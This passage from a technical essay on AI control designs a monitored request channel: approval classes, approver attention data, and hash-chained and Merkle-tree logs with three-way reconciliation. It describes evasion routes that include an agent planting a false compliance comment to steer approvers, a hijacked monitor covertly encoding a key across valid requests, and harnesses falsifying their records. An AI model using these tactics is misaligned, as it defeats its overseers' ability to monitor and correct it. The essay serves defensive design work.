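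| Copy the whole disk and memory | Two people | May include passwords and customers' data |
| Raise the daily budget | Two people | Weakens the limit on everything else |

A class approval can easily become too broad. In manual mode, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asks its user before it runs a command, but users can write rules that allow some commands in advance. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 49.5% of active command-line users had written such a rule for shell commands in June 2026. Many of these rules allowed any Python program, which permits almost anything. A fixed vocabulary avoids this problem because approving "hash a listed file" covers exactly fifty requests.

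Approvals can also outlast the reasons for them. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that an attacker may exploit outdated permissions if a system checks them only at start-up. A class approval should therefore end with the run, and any operator should be able to suspend it sooner.

### What the approver should see

For a request to raise the logging level, the approver's screen might show:

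| Field | Example | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Code and index | 4, 2 | The monitor's message |
| Fixed meaning | Record the full output of every command | The vocabulary |
| Reason | 3: a listed file has changed | A fixed list of sixteen reasons |
| Remaining budget | 9 of 24 requests today | The broker's counter |
| Deadline | 14:40, then refuse | The broker's clock |

The monitor's two-byte message has four spare bits, which could encode one of sixteen reasons for the request. Designers would have to drop the rule that these bits are always zero. The broker would show the reason to the approver and leave it out of the message to the host. The reason may be wrong, since the monitor chose it. If a simple rule triggered the request, ordinary software can supply the reason instead.

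Knowing how many requests the monitor has left in its budget helps the approver judge whether another is worth approving. The approver might refuse a routine request when only two are left, or wonder why the monitor has used twenty by mid-morning.

The screen should not contain a free-text explanation. Suppose the coding agent tries to keep the logging level low by writing this comment in a file: "Full logging exposes customers' card numbers, see compliance ticket 881." The monitor repeats the comment in its explanation of the request. The approver has never heard of ticket 881 but refuses the request to avoid causing a data breach.

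In a request channel, an agent with something to hide often gains when the approver refuses the monitor's request, so refusing is not automatically safe. This differs from Claude Code, where a misbehaving agent gains when the user approves its action. Approving a request can also help the agent, for instance if the request is harmless and uses up the budget.

Anthropic dealt with a similar problem when it built auto mode, in which a language model approves or blocks Claude Code's actions in place of the user. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that this approver sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's prose or the output of its tools, so that it judges "what the agent did, not what the agent said". When Anthropic included the prose and the output, the approver did worse on a test of actions that went beyond what users had authorised.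 That test had only 52 examples and measured a model, not people, but a persuasive excuse could plausibly mislead either.

Leaving text out can remove information that an approver needs. If the agent tries to cancel a job that the user never named, the automated approver can't tell whether the agent looked up the job's name or invented it. A human approver may also need to read the log lines behind a request. The monitor's side can show these lines on a separate screen, as plain text without links, under the heading "Written by the monitored system". This keeps the agent's text off the broker.

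A request can also hide a second action behind a reasonable first one. In an example from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, a malicious insider tells an agent to install a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and the agent does both. If one code combines several procedures, the screen should list each one. The approval should apply only to the code and index on the screen. *Control Groups*, from the software company HashiCorp, describes a comparable arrangement for access to stored secrets. The requester receives a temporary token instead of the data, and the token releases the original request once the required people have agreed.

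### How long approval takes

If requests arrive hourly and an approver spends two minutes on each, approval takes 48 minutes a day. That is manageable for one high-risk test, but the requests arrive day and night. An approver working an eight-hour shift would see about eight of them, and the rest would need another approver or have to wait.

At the same speed, 1,000 requests take about 33 hours, or more than four shifts. A company with 1,000 agents would reach this number if each monitor needed one approval a day. If people had to approve all 24 requests for every agent, the work would take 800 hours a day, or 100 shifts.

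Approving requests by class makes the workload realistic. Suppose only changes to the logging level need a person's approval, and each monitor requests one every ten days. The monitors for the 1,000 agents then make about 100 such requests a day, which take three hours and twenty minutes to review at two minutes each.

The broker should keep a request that is waiting for approval separate from the request due in the next slot. Otherwise, a request to raise the logging level could hold up an urgent hash request that needs no approval.

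### How carefully people review requests

Anthropic first reported that Claude Code's users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and in August 2026 it put the figure at 97%. Most commands are probably harmless, so the high rate doesn't prove that users were careless. But the same users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval. They may have rejected many plans for reasons unrelated to safety, though the difference suggests that people pay more attention to a whole plan than to one command among dozens.

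Anthropic also commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on coding tasks in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), including 800 that testers had approved. Testers refused six that auto mode had allowed.

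Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these figures compare different people. The testers who reached 50 prompts may have been less careful from the start.

The study probably exaggerates how badly approvers would do in a request channel. The testers had no project of their own to protect, and careful review may have slowed the work they were paid for. Anthropic published the results to explain why it was making auto mode the default, so an independent repeat would be valuable. Even so, most testers approved clearly dangerous prompts, which is strong evidence against relying on a person who sees many similar prompts.

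Anthropic also looked at sessions from real use that its safety systems had flagged, and used a model to grade the harm in each. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. Users had chosen their own mode, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

Anthropic's automated approver missed 17% of the 52 real examples it was tested on. In those cases, it usually recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed, for instance because the user had approved a similar action earlier. A request channel has less need for such a model because ordinary software can check a code, an index and a budget.

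### GRR

Google developed GRR Rapid Response to investigate company computers remotely. *Distributed forensics and incident response in the enterprise* (Cohen, Bilby and Caronni, 2011) describes how investigators use it to read a machine's disk and memory over a network. A program called the client carries out requests on each machine, much like the collector. An investigator can start a "flow" on one machine or a "hunt" across many. Google has used GRR internally, in a slightly different configuration from the public version, according to *Digital Forensics and Incident Response in the Cloud* (Cohen, 2018).

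GRR combines approvals, limits and records in one system. GRR's *Approval-based workflow* lets investigators search for machines and look at hunt results without approval. They need another user's approval to browse a machine's files, start a flow or download the files that a hunt collected. Only an administrator can approve a new hunt. The investigator must type a reason, which the approver sees along with details of the machine or hunt. A free-text reason is sensible here because an employee writes it, whereas a monitor writing one might repeat what it had just read in the agent's logs.

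By default, a hunt can use at most 600 seconds of processor time and 100 MB of network traffic on each machine. GRR's *Hunt Limits, DOs and DONTs* adds that after 1,000 machines, average use per machine must also stay below 60 seconds and 10 MB. GRR's default rate is 20 machines a minute, according to a comparison by Velociraptor (2019), a similar tool. At that rate, a hunt takes 50 minutes to reach 1,000 machines, which gives people time to stop it if it causes trouble.

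GRR can treat requests differently by type. Its optional *Rapid hunts* feature removes the rate limit for certain hunts that only read file details or compute hashes, but keeps it for hunts that download files. GRR's *Authorization and Auditing* describes a log of every request to the server, with the user's name, the time and the result.

GRR also shows how approval can fail. Approvals are off by default, and the standard setting gives every user full access. Whoever schedules a hunt can override its resource limits. According to GRR's *Hunt Controls*, a hunt pauses when it reaches its limit on the number of machines, but a user can then raise or remove the limit, and this "doesn't require re-approval". An investigator could therefore get approval for ten machines and then search the whole company. In a request channel, the broker should cancel an approval if anything about the request changes.

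### One approver or two

A second approver protects against one person's mistake or an intruder who has stolen one person's password. In Google Cloud's *Privileged Access Manager V1 API*, an administrator can require several members of a group to agree, and each person can approve only once. Pub.dev's *requiredApproverCount property* describes another Google Cloud setting, which requires at least two approvers but always fewer than the total number available. With three approvers, any two are enough, so one can be away.

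The benefit of a second approver depends on how carefully each person reads. If each approver catches 13.6% of bad requests, as in Anthropic's experiment, and their mistakes are independent, two approvers catch about 25%. If both are tired and each catches only 5%, together they catch about 10%, less than the 17% that one fresh approver catches alone. Real approvers may do even worse together if each assumes the other has checked. Reducing the number of requests probably helps more than adding an approver.

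Requiring two approvers also makes a good request more likely to go unapproved. If each approver is independently unavailable 10% of the time, a request that needs both is held up 19% of the time, compared with 10% for a single approver. Requiring approval from any two of three people reduces this to about 3%.

Some products also make a single refusal final. BeyondTrust's *Configure Approvals* describes a tool for controlling access to passwords in which no approver can override another's refusal. In a request channel, this rule would let an agent block a request by misleading one person. For a request to copy the host's memory, a better rule is to send it if any two of three approvers agree to it, and to report any disagreement to whoever is in charge of the run.

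### When nobody responds

If nobody responds before the deadline, the broker can refuse the request or release it. Google Cloud refuses requests in this situation when a customer requires its staff to get permission before viewing customer data. Google Cloud's *Approving Access Approval requests* explains that staff have no access until someone approves. The system dismisses a request after 14 days, or sooner if it expires, and each approval has an end date.

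Refusing a request has a downside for the customer. Google's *Access Approvals* for its Workspace office software warns that support takes longer while staff wait for permission. Google also says its staff may need to bypass approval in some situations, such as certain outages and legal requests.

Automatically releasing a request when the approver doesn't respond is easier to justify in a request channel than in most systems, because the requests only collect information and a delay may help the agent. If unanswered requests were refused, an agent could block the monitor's investigation by keeping the approver busy. But automatic release lets a hijacked monitor get a request through by waiting until the approver is asleep, so the approval step would give little protection for data as sensitive as a copy of the host's memory.

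A code that is safe to release when nobody responds is usually safe enough to approve as a class. The exception is a request that people want a chance to stop, such as a change to the logging level just before a deadline for other work. A request using any other code that needs a person's approval should be refused if nobody responds by a deadline, set in minutes rather than days. While it waits, the monitor can still hash files, list processes and use any other codes approved as a class.

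The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners similarly recommend that agents stop by default and refer uncertain cases to people. Anthropic's auto mode stops and asks the user after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session, and ends the program if there is no way to ask. If nobody responds to an important request, operators can pause the agent in a high-risk test or alert a second team in routine use, much as they can when the broker fails.

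### Judgement or formality

Some security writers think human approval has become a formality. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* draws this conclusion from Anthropic's 93% figure. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, also warn against treating "an available takeover button as proof of effective control". The six agencies nevertheless call human approval an important control, particularly for high-impact or hard-to-reverse actions.

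The evidence supports human approval of a small number of unusual requests much better than approval of every request. An approver has little to add to "hash file 7" and will probably give the hundredth such request no thought. A request to copy a disk that contains customers' data requires judgment, because the decision may depend on a contract or on what else is happening that day. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems. Its *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer, Kai, who lets auto mode approve all his coding work but checks each action himself when it affects other teams.

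Operators can measure whether their approvers are paying attention by repeating Anthropic's experiment on a small scale. Software could occasionally show an approver a test request that they ought to refuse, such as one for a full memory copy with "routine check" as the reason. The broker would discard the test request whatever the answer. Some test requests should deserve approval, or a person who refuses everything would get a perfect score. If approvers do badly, operators should send them fewer requests before they consider adding more people.

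## A complete record of every request

An approver's decision protects the channel only if the broker follows it, so someone has to be able to check afterwards what the broker sent. This requires a complete record of the channel. A record is complete if it has an entry for every request, refusal, approval, delivery, answer and timeout, and if no request can leave the broker without an entry.

A log can have integrity, meaning that nobody has altered its entries since they were recorded, without being complete. Some designs guarantee only integrity. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which describes a log for AI agents, lists completeness as "an explicit non-goal" because the recorder can't ensure that every event reaches it.

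No single machine can write the whole record of a request channel. The broker accepts nothing from the host, so it can't tell whether a message arrived or what came back. Three machines can divide the work:

| Event | Who writes the entry |
|---|---|
| The monitor submits a request, valid or not | Broker |
| The broker draws a random request | Broker |
| A person approves, refuses or misses the deadline | Broker |
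| The broker refuses or releases a message | Broker |
| The message travels down the cable to the host | Cable recorder |
| An answer arrives and passes or fails its checks | Monitor's side |
| The deadline passes without an answer | Monitor's side |

The cable recorder receives a copy of everything the broker sends to the host. An optical splitter like the one in Story and den Besten's diode can supply the copy. A recorder without a transmitter can't add anything to the cable. All three machines send their entries over one-way links to a log server, which only stores them. The sequence number shows which entries belong to the same message.

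Vault, HashiCorp's program for storing passwords and keys, links its log entries in a similar way. HashiCorp's *Audit devices* explains that each request and its response share an identifier, and that the log leaves out "a few paths", such as health checks. A request channel can avoid such exceptions by also recording the code 0 messages, which adds only 1,440 short entries a day for one host.

### Writing the entry before sending the request

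Besides the log entry that the broker writes before each message, it should write a second one afterwards, which helps it work out what happened if it crashes. Suppose it is about to send a hash request in the 09:01 slot:

1. It writes "about to send message 541, code 2, index 7" to its disk and waits for the disk to confirm that the entry is stored.
2. It sends the message.
3. It writes "sent message 541".

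If the broker crashes during this process, it may find the first entry without the second when it restarts, leaving it unclear whether the message was sent. The broker should mark the request as unresolved and not repeat it. The cable recorder's entry will usually show whether the message was sent.

Website security has a precedent for logging an action before taking it. Browsers use certificates to check that they have reached the right website, and organisations called certificate authorities issue them. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, describes a system in which an authority can submit a certificate to a public log before issuing it. The log returns a signed timestamp, and browsers can reject any certificate that lacks one.

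A request channel could use the same method. The log server would add its own authentication tag to each message, and the collector would reject any message without it. A hijacked broker could still send bytes to the host, but it could not get a working collector to act on an unlogged request. The drawbacks are that messages would be longer and the log server would need a link back to the broker, which it otherwise would not.

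If the log is unavailable, the broker should stop sending. Vault likewise refuses to respond when no log device can record the request. HashiCorp strongly recommends using several devices, since Vault needs only one successful write to respond. But if one device hangs instead of reporting an error, Vault waits for it and every request stalls. A broker with two disks should therefore treat a write as failed after a set time.

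The US catalogue of security controls requires organisations to alert staff when logging fails, and counts full storage as a failure, according to csf.tools' *Response to Audit Logging Process Failures*. A stricter entry, reproduced in myctrl.tools' *Shutdown On Failure*, requires a full shutdown, a partial shutdown or a reduced mode of operation when logging fails, unless there is another way to log. A partial shutdown suits a request channel best, because telemetry can continue while requests stop.

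Operators should test this rule before relying on it. In the forum post *Vault file audit log availability behaviour*, a user reports that Vault kept working after they deleted its log file. This is probably because a Linux program can keep writing to a deleted file it already has open. The writes succeed, but the entries disappear when the program closes the file. The copies on the log server would reveal such a loss.

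### A chain of hashes

A hash chain makes later changes to the log detectable. Let H be a hash function such as SHA-256, which produces 32 bytes, and let eᵢ be the text of entry i. The log server starts with a fixed value h₀ and computes a new hash for each entry:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ H(eᵢ))

The symbol ‖ means joining two values end to end. Each hash depends on its entry and the hash before it, so h₃ depends on all of the first three entries. If someone later changes entry 2 from "hash file 7" to "hash file 8", h₂ and every hash after it no longer match.

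*aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a system that authorises agents' actions from outside their host and uses a chain like this. Its checking program reports where the chain first breaks and whether the cause is a missing number, a wrong previous hash or an altered row.

An intruder who controls the whole log can rewrite an entry and recompute every later hash, and the new chain will pass all these checks. The intruder can also delete the last hundred entries, because what remains is still a valid chain. Someone outside the intruder's reach therefore needs a copy of a recent hash. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) similarly points out that if operators run the log themselves, outsiders still have to trust them. For the request channel, the log server could send its latest hash to an outside auditor every hour.

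A chain is simple but slow to check. To prove that one entry belongs to a chain of a million, the log server must supply the hash of every later entry, which averages half a million hashes, or 16 MB. In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, Crosby and Wallach (2009) put the equivalent figure at 800 MB for a log of 80 million events, compared with 3 KB for their own tree-based design.

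### From a chain to a Merkle tree

A Merkle tree combines hashes in pairs. With eight entries, the log server builds it in four steps:

1. It hashes each entry, which gives L₁ to L₈.
2. It hashes these in pairs, so that L₁ and L₂ give P₁₂, L₃ and L₄ give P₃₄, and so on.
3. It hashes the pairs together. P₁₂ and P₃₄ give Q₁₄, and the other two give Q₅₈.
4. It hashes Q₁₄ and Q₅₈ to get a single value, the root.

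Before hashing, Laurie and colleagues' standard puts a 0 byte in front of each entry and a 1 byte in front of each pair of hashes, so that nobody can pass off a pair as an entry.

To prove that entry 3 is in the log, the server supplies the entry and three hashes: L₄, P₁₂ and Q₅₈. An auditor who already has the root hashes entry 3 to get L₃, then combines it with L₄ to get P₃₄. The auditor combines that with P₁₂ to get Q₁₄, and combines Q₁₄ with Q₅₈. If the result equals the root, the entry is in the log. To substitute a different entry, a forger would have to find two inputs with the same hash, which nobody knows how to do for SHA-256.

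Each doubling of the log adds only one hash to the proof. As *Transparent Logs for Skeptical Clients* (2019) explains, a log of n entries needs about log₂ n hashes. A million is slightly less than 2²⁰, so:

log₂ 1,000,000 ≈ 19.9, or 20 hashes
20 × 32 bytes = 640 bytes

A second kind of proof shows that the log has only grown. The auditor keeps yesterday's root, and the server supplies enough hashes to compute both yesterday's root and today's from the same parts. If both match, every entry from yesterday is still there, unchanged and in the same order. For a log of n entries, Laurie and colleagues give the maximum proof length as log₂ n, rounded up, plus one. For a million entries, that is 21 hashes, or 672 bytes.

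At one entry a minute, a log for one host takes almost two years to reach a million entries. An auditor could download all of it, so a chain is enough for a single test. A tree is more useful when one broker serves many hosts. With 300 hosts and a message a minute to each, the log passes a million entries in under two and a half days. A tree also lets operators prove that one customer's entry is in the log without disclosing anyone else's.

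To keep entries private, the log server should add a random value to each one before hashing it. The proof for entry 3 includes the hash of entry 4, and a request has only 312 valid forms, so a customer could otherwise hash every possible entry until one matched. Random fields are dangerous in messages to the host, but these values leave the log only with the entry they protect.

### What the proofs leave open

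Both structures make later changes detectable, but Crosby and Wallach stress that nobody can detect tampering unless somebody examines the log. They also warn that a dishonest log server could show different versions to different people, so auditors need to compare the roots they have received. This is easy here, since the operators and an outside auditor can each keep one 32-byte root a day.

The proofs don't show that an entry is true. If a hijacked broker records "hash file 7" and sends something else, the false entry still gets a valid proof. A hash chain would likewise have preserved the falsehoods that agents put in transcripts in July 2026.

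The proofs also can't show that nothing bypassed the log. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) gives a short argument for this that also applies to request channels. Suppose the log contains 24 requests, all of them permitted. Imagine a second history that is identical except that someone also sent a forbidden request by another route. The log is the same in both histories, including every hash. Anyone who reads only the log must reach the same verdict on both, so they can't establish from it that every request was permitted.

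Zhao and colleagues illustrate the problem with a constructed case about a firm whose agent sends emails. The agent's log is signed, hash-chained and valid, and it lists three external emails with attachments, but the firm's mail gateway shows four. Nobody can tell whether the agent sent the fourth, because a person might have used the same account. They class such an email as "undecidable" and apply the same label when a record that should settle the question has been lost. A violation is easier to establish than compliance, because one authenticated email with no recorded approval disproves the claim that a person approved every email, as long as the record of approvals is complete.

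The remedy in both settings is a second record kept by an independent writer. This is the main reason to add the cable recorder to a request channel.

### Reconciling three counts

Reconciliation means comparing records that different parties kept of the same events. In the request channel, the software that packs the monitor's two-byte messages counts the requests it issues, the broker counts those it releases, and the collector reports how many it received.

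Suppose that the monitor issues 14 requests in a day, the broker refuses two of them, and the broker adds 12 random ones. The broker should release 14 − 2 + 12 = 24 requests, and the collector should receive 24. (These figures leave out code 0.)

| Expected from the monitor's count | Released by the broker | Received, according to the collector | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 24 | 24 | The counts agree |
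| 24 | 23 | 23 | Loss between the monitor and the broker |
| 24 | 25 | 25 | Forgery: the broker accepted a request that the monitor did not issue |
| 24 | 24 | 23 | Loss between the broker and the host, or a false report from the collector |
| 24 | 24 | 25 | Bypass: a request reached the host without a release entry, or the collector invented one |

Equal totals can hide two errors that offset each other. If one logged request gets lost and another request bypasses the log, the collector still receives 24. Software should therefore match individual messages by sequence number, code and index.

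The collector's count is weak evidence because the collector runs on the agent's host. If the agent has taken it over, the collector can report any number. It could report 23 to make a request look lost, 24 to hide one that had bypassed the log, or 25 to cast suspicion on the broker. It could also forge the extra message with a valid tag, because it shares a key with the broker. The operators might then shut down a broker that was working properly.

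The cable recorder's log is enough to resolve most of these cases. If the broker logged 24 releases and the recorder stored 24 messages that were not code 0, a 25th receipt did not come over the cable. The messages are encrypted, so the recorder can only store them, and a trusted program with the key must read them later. The recorder covers only that cable, so if administrators can log in to the host over another connection, a request could arrive that way without appearing in any of the records.

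*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested how much an independent record helps. A harness, the program that runs an agent's tool calls, usually also writes the record of the agent's work. In all sixteen harnesses whose code the researchers examined, only the harness wrote the record. They then gave one harness a hash chain and made it falsify its record in 28 runs, leaving out a reply from the model in half of them and inventing a sentence in the other half. The hash chain passed its check every time. A separate ledger, which logged traffic to the model and activity on the machine, exposed all 28 falsified records.

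Dai and colleagues compared the harness's record with the ledger. They counted anything only in the ledger as an omission, and anything only in the record as an invention or an alteration. In a later test with rules fixed in advance, the comparison found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. It also exposed a real fault in SWE-agent, a popular harness, which had left some of the model's tool calls out of its records in 19 of 28 runs.

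Two problems in Dai and colleagues' work would also affect a request channel. When they asked a language model to get around the rules, it succeeded by repeating a genuine sentence from the record, because one line in the ledger could match both copies. They fixed this by allowing each line to match only once. Likewise, each release should account for only one receipt. In another test, the original rules wrongly flagged 37 of 115 unaltered records, mostly because a run's last tool output never goes back to the model. Further exemptions reduced this to one, but the researchers wrote some of them after seeing the records. Before a run begins, designers of a channel should list harmless mismatches, such as a message still in transit when the count ends.

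### Who may read the log

Software should do the routine comparison, because people and language models are poor at noticing a falsified record by reading it. Dai and colleagues had twenty people read altered and unaltered records, three per record. By majority vote, the readers identified 37% of the altered records and wrongly suspected 10% of the unaltered ones. The best language models did somewhat better but missed about half of the alterations unless they also wrongly suspected many unaltered records.

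People still need access to the log to investigate a mismatch, and at least one of them should be someone who does not administer the broker. Otherwise, an administrator who had misused the broker could be the only person checking. The monitor's language model doesn't need the log because it already receives the answers to its requests. Old entries would only expose it again to earlier text from the agent, which could influence it.

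Stored answers can contain hostile text that the agent wrote months earlier. In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, Pandey and Bhujang (2026) found that text planted in security logs could mislead an older language model analysing them, and that their defences reduced the problem but did not remove it. Hostile text can also mislead human investigators, who might never see an important entry because some control characters make a terminal hide or overwrite a line.

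The log server can avoid most of this by keeping the text of answers out of the log. Each entry would contain only a hash of the answer and fixed fields such as the code, time and result. The text would go into separate storage, where an investigator could open it as plain text, much as an approver does. Someone could then read a year of entries without seeing any text the agent wrote. Separate storage also makes it possible to delete customers' data. In *aiAuthZ*, operators can erase stored content after a set period and the chain still passes its checks, because it covers only hashes of the content.

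The monitored system must not be able to read any of this log. The log shows which files the monitor asked about and which requests the broker drew at random, so an agent that read it could tell real suspicions from spot checks. It could also learn which requests people tend to refuse and when nobody responds. The operators should keep the log off any network, repository or search tool the agent can use, and away from other agents that might pass on its contents. They can safely give the root to outside auditors, since it reveals nothing about the entries.

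### Detecting misuse only afterwards

A log records misuse but does not stop it. Laurie and colleagues write that certificate logs "do not themselves prevent misissuance" but allow the people affected to detect it. If a request reveals the monitor's suspicions to an agent, even a good record can't undo the disclosure.

To shorten the delay, software could compare the broker's entries with the cable recorder's after every slot and close the channel at the first message without a release entry. That would limit a hijacked broker to about a minute of unlogged messages, although even one message might do harm. For the few sensitive requests, such as a full copy of the host's memory, the broker could write the entry ten minutes before sending the message, so that a second person has time to cancel the request.

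The objection is strongest when a hijacked monitor sends only valid requests. It could encode a 128-bit key in sixteen requests, within a budget of 24. Reconciling the counts would not catch this because they would all match, and a person might not find sixteen hash requests odd. But the log contains every request and the time it was sent. If investigators later discover the hijacking by other means, they can use the log to work out the most the host could have learned through the channel, and change the key.
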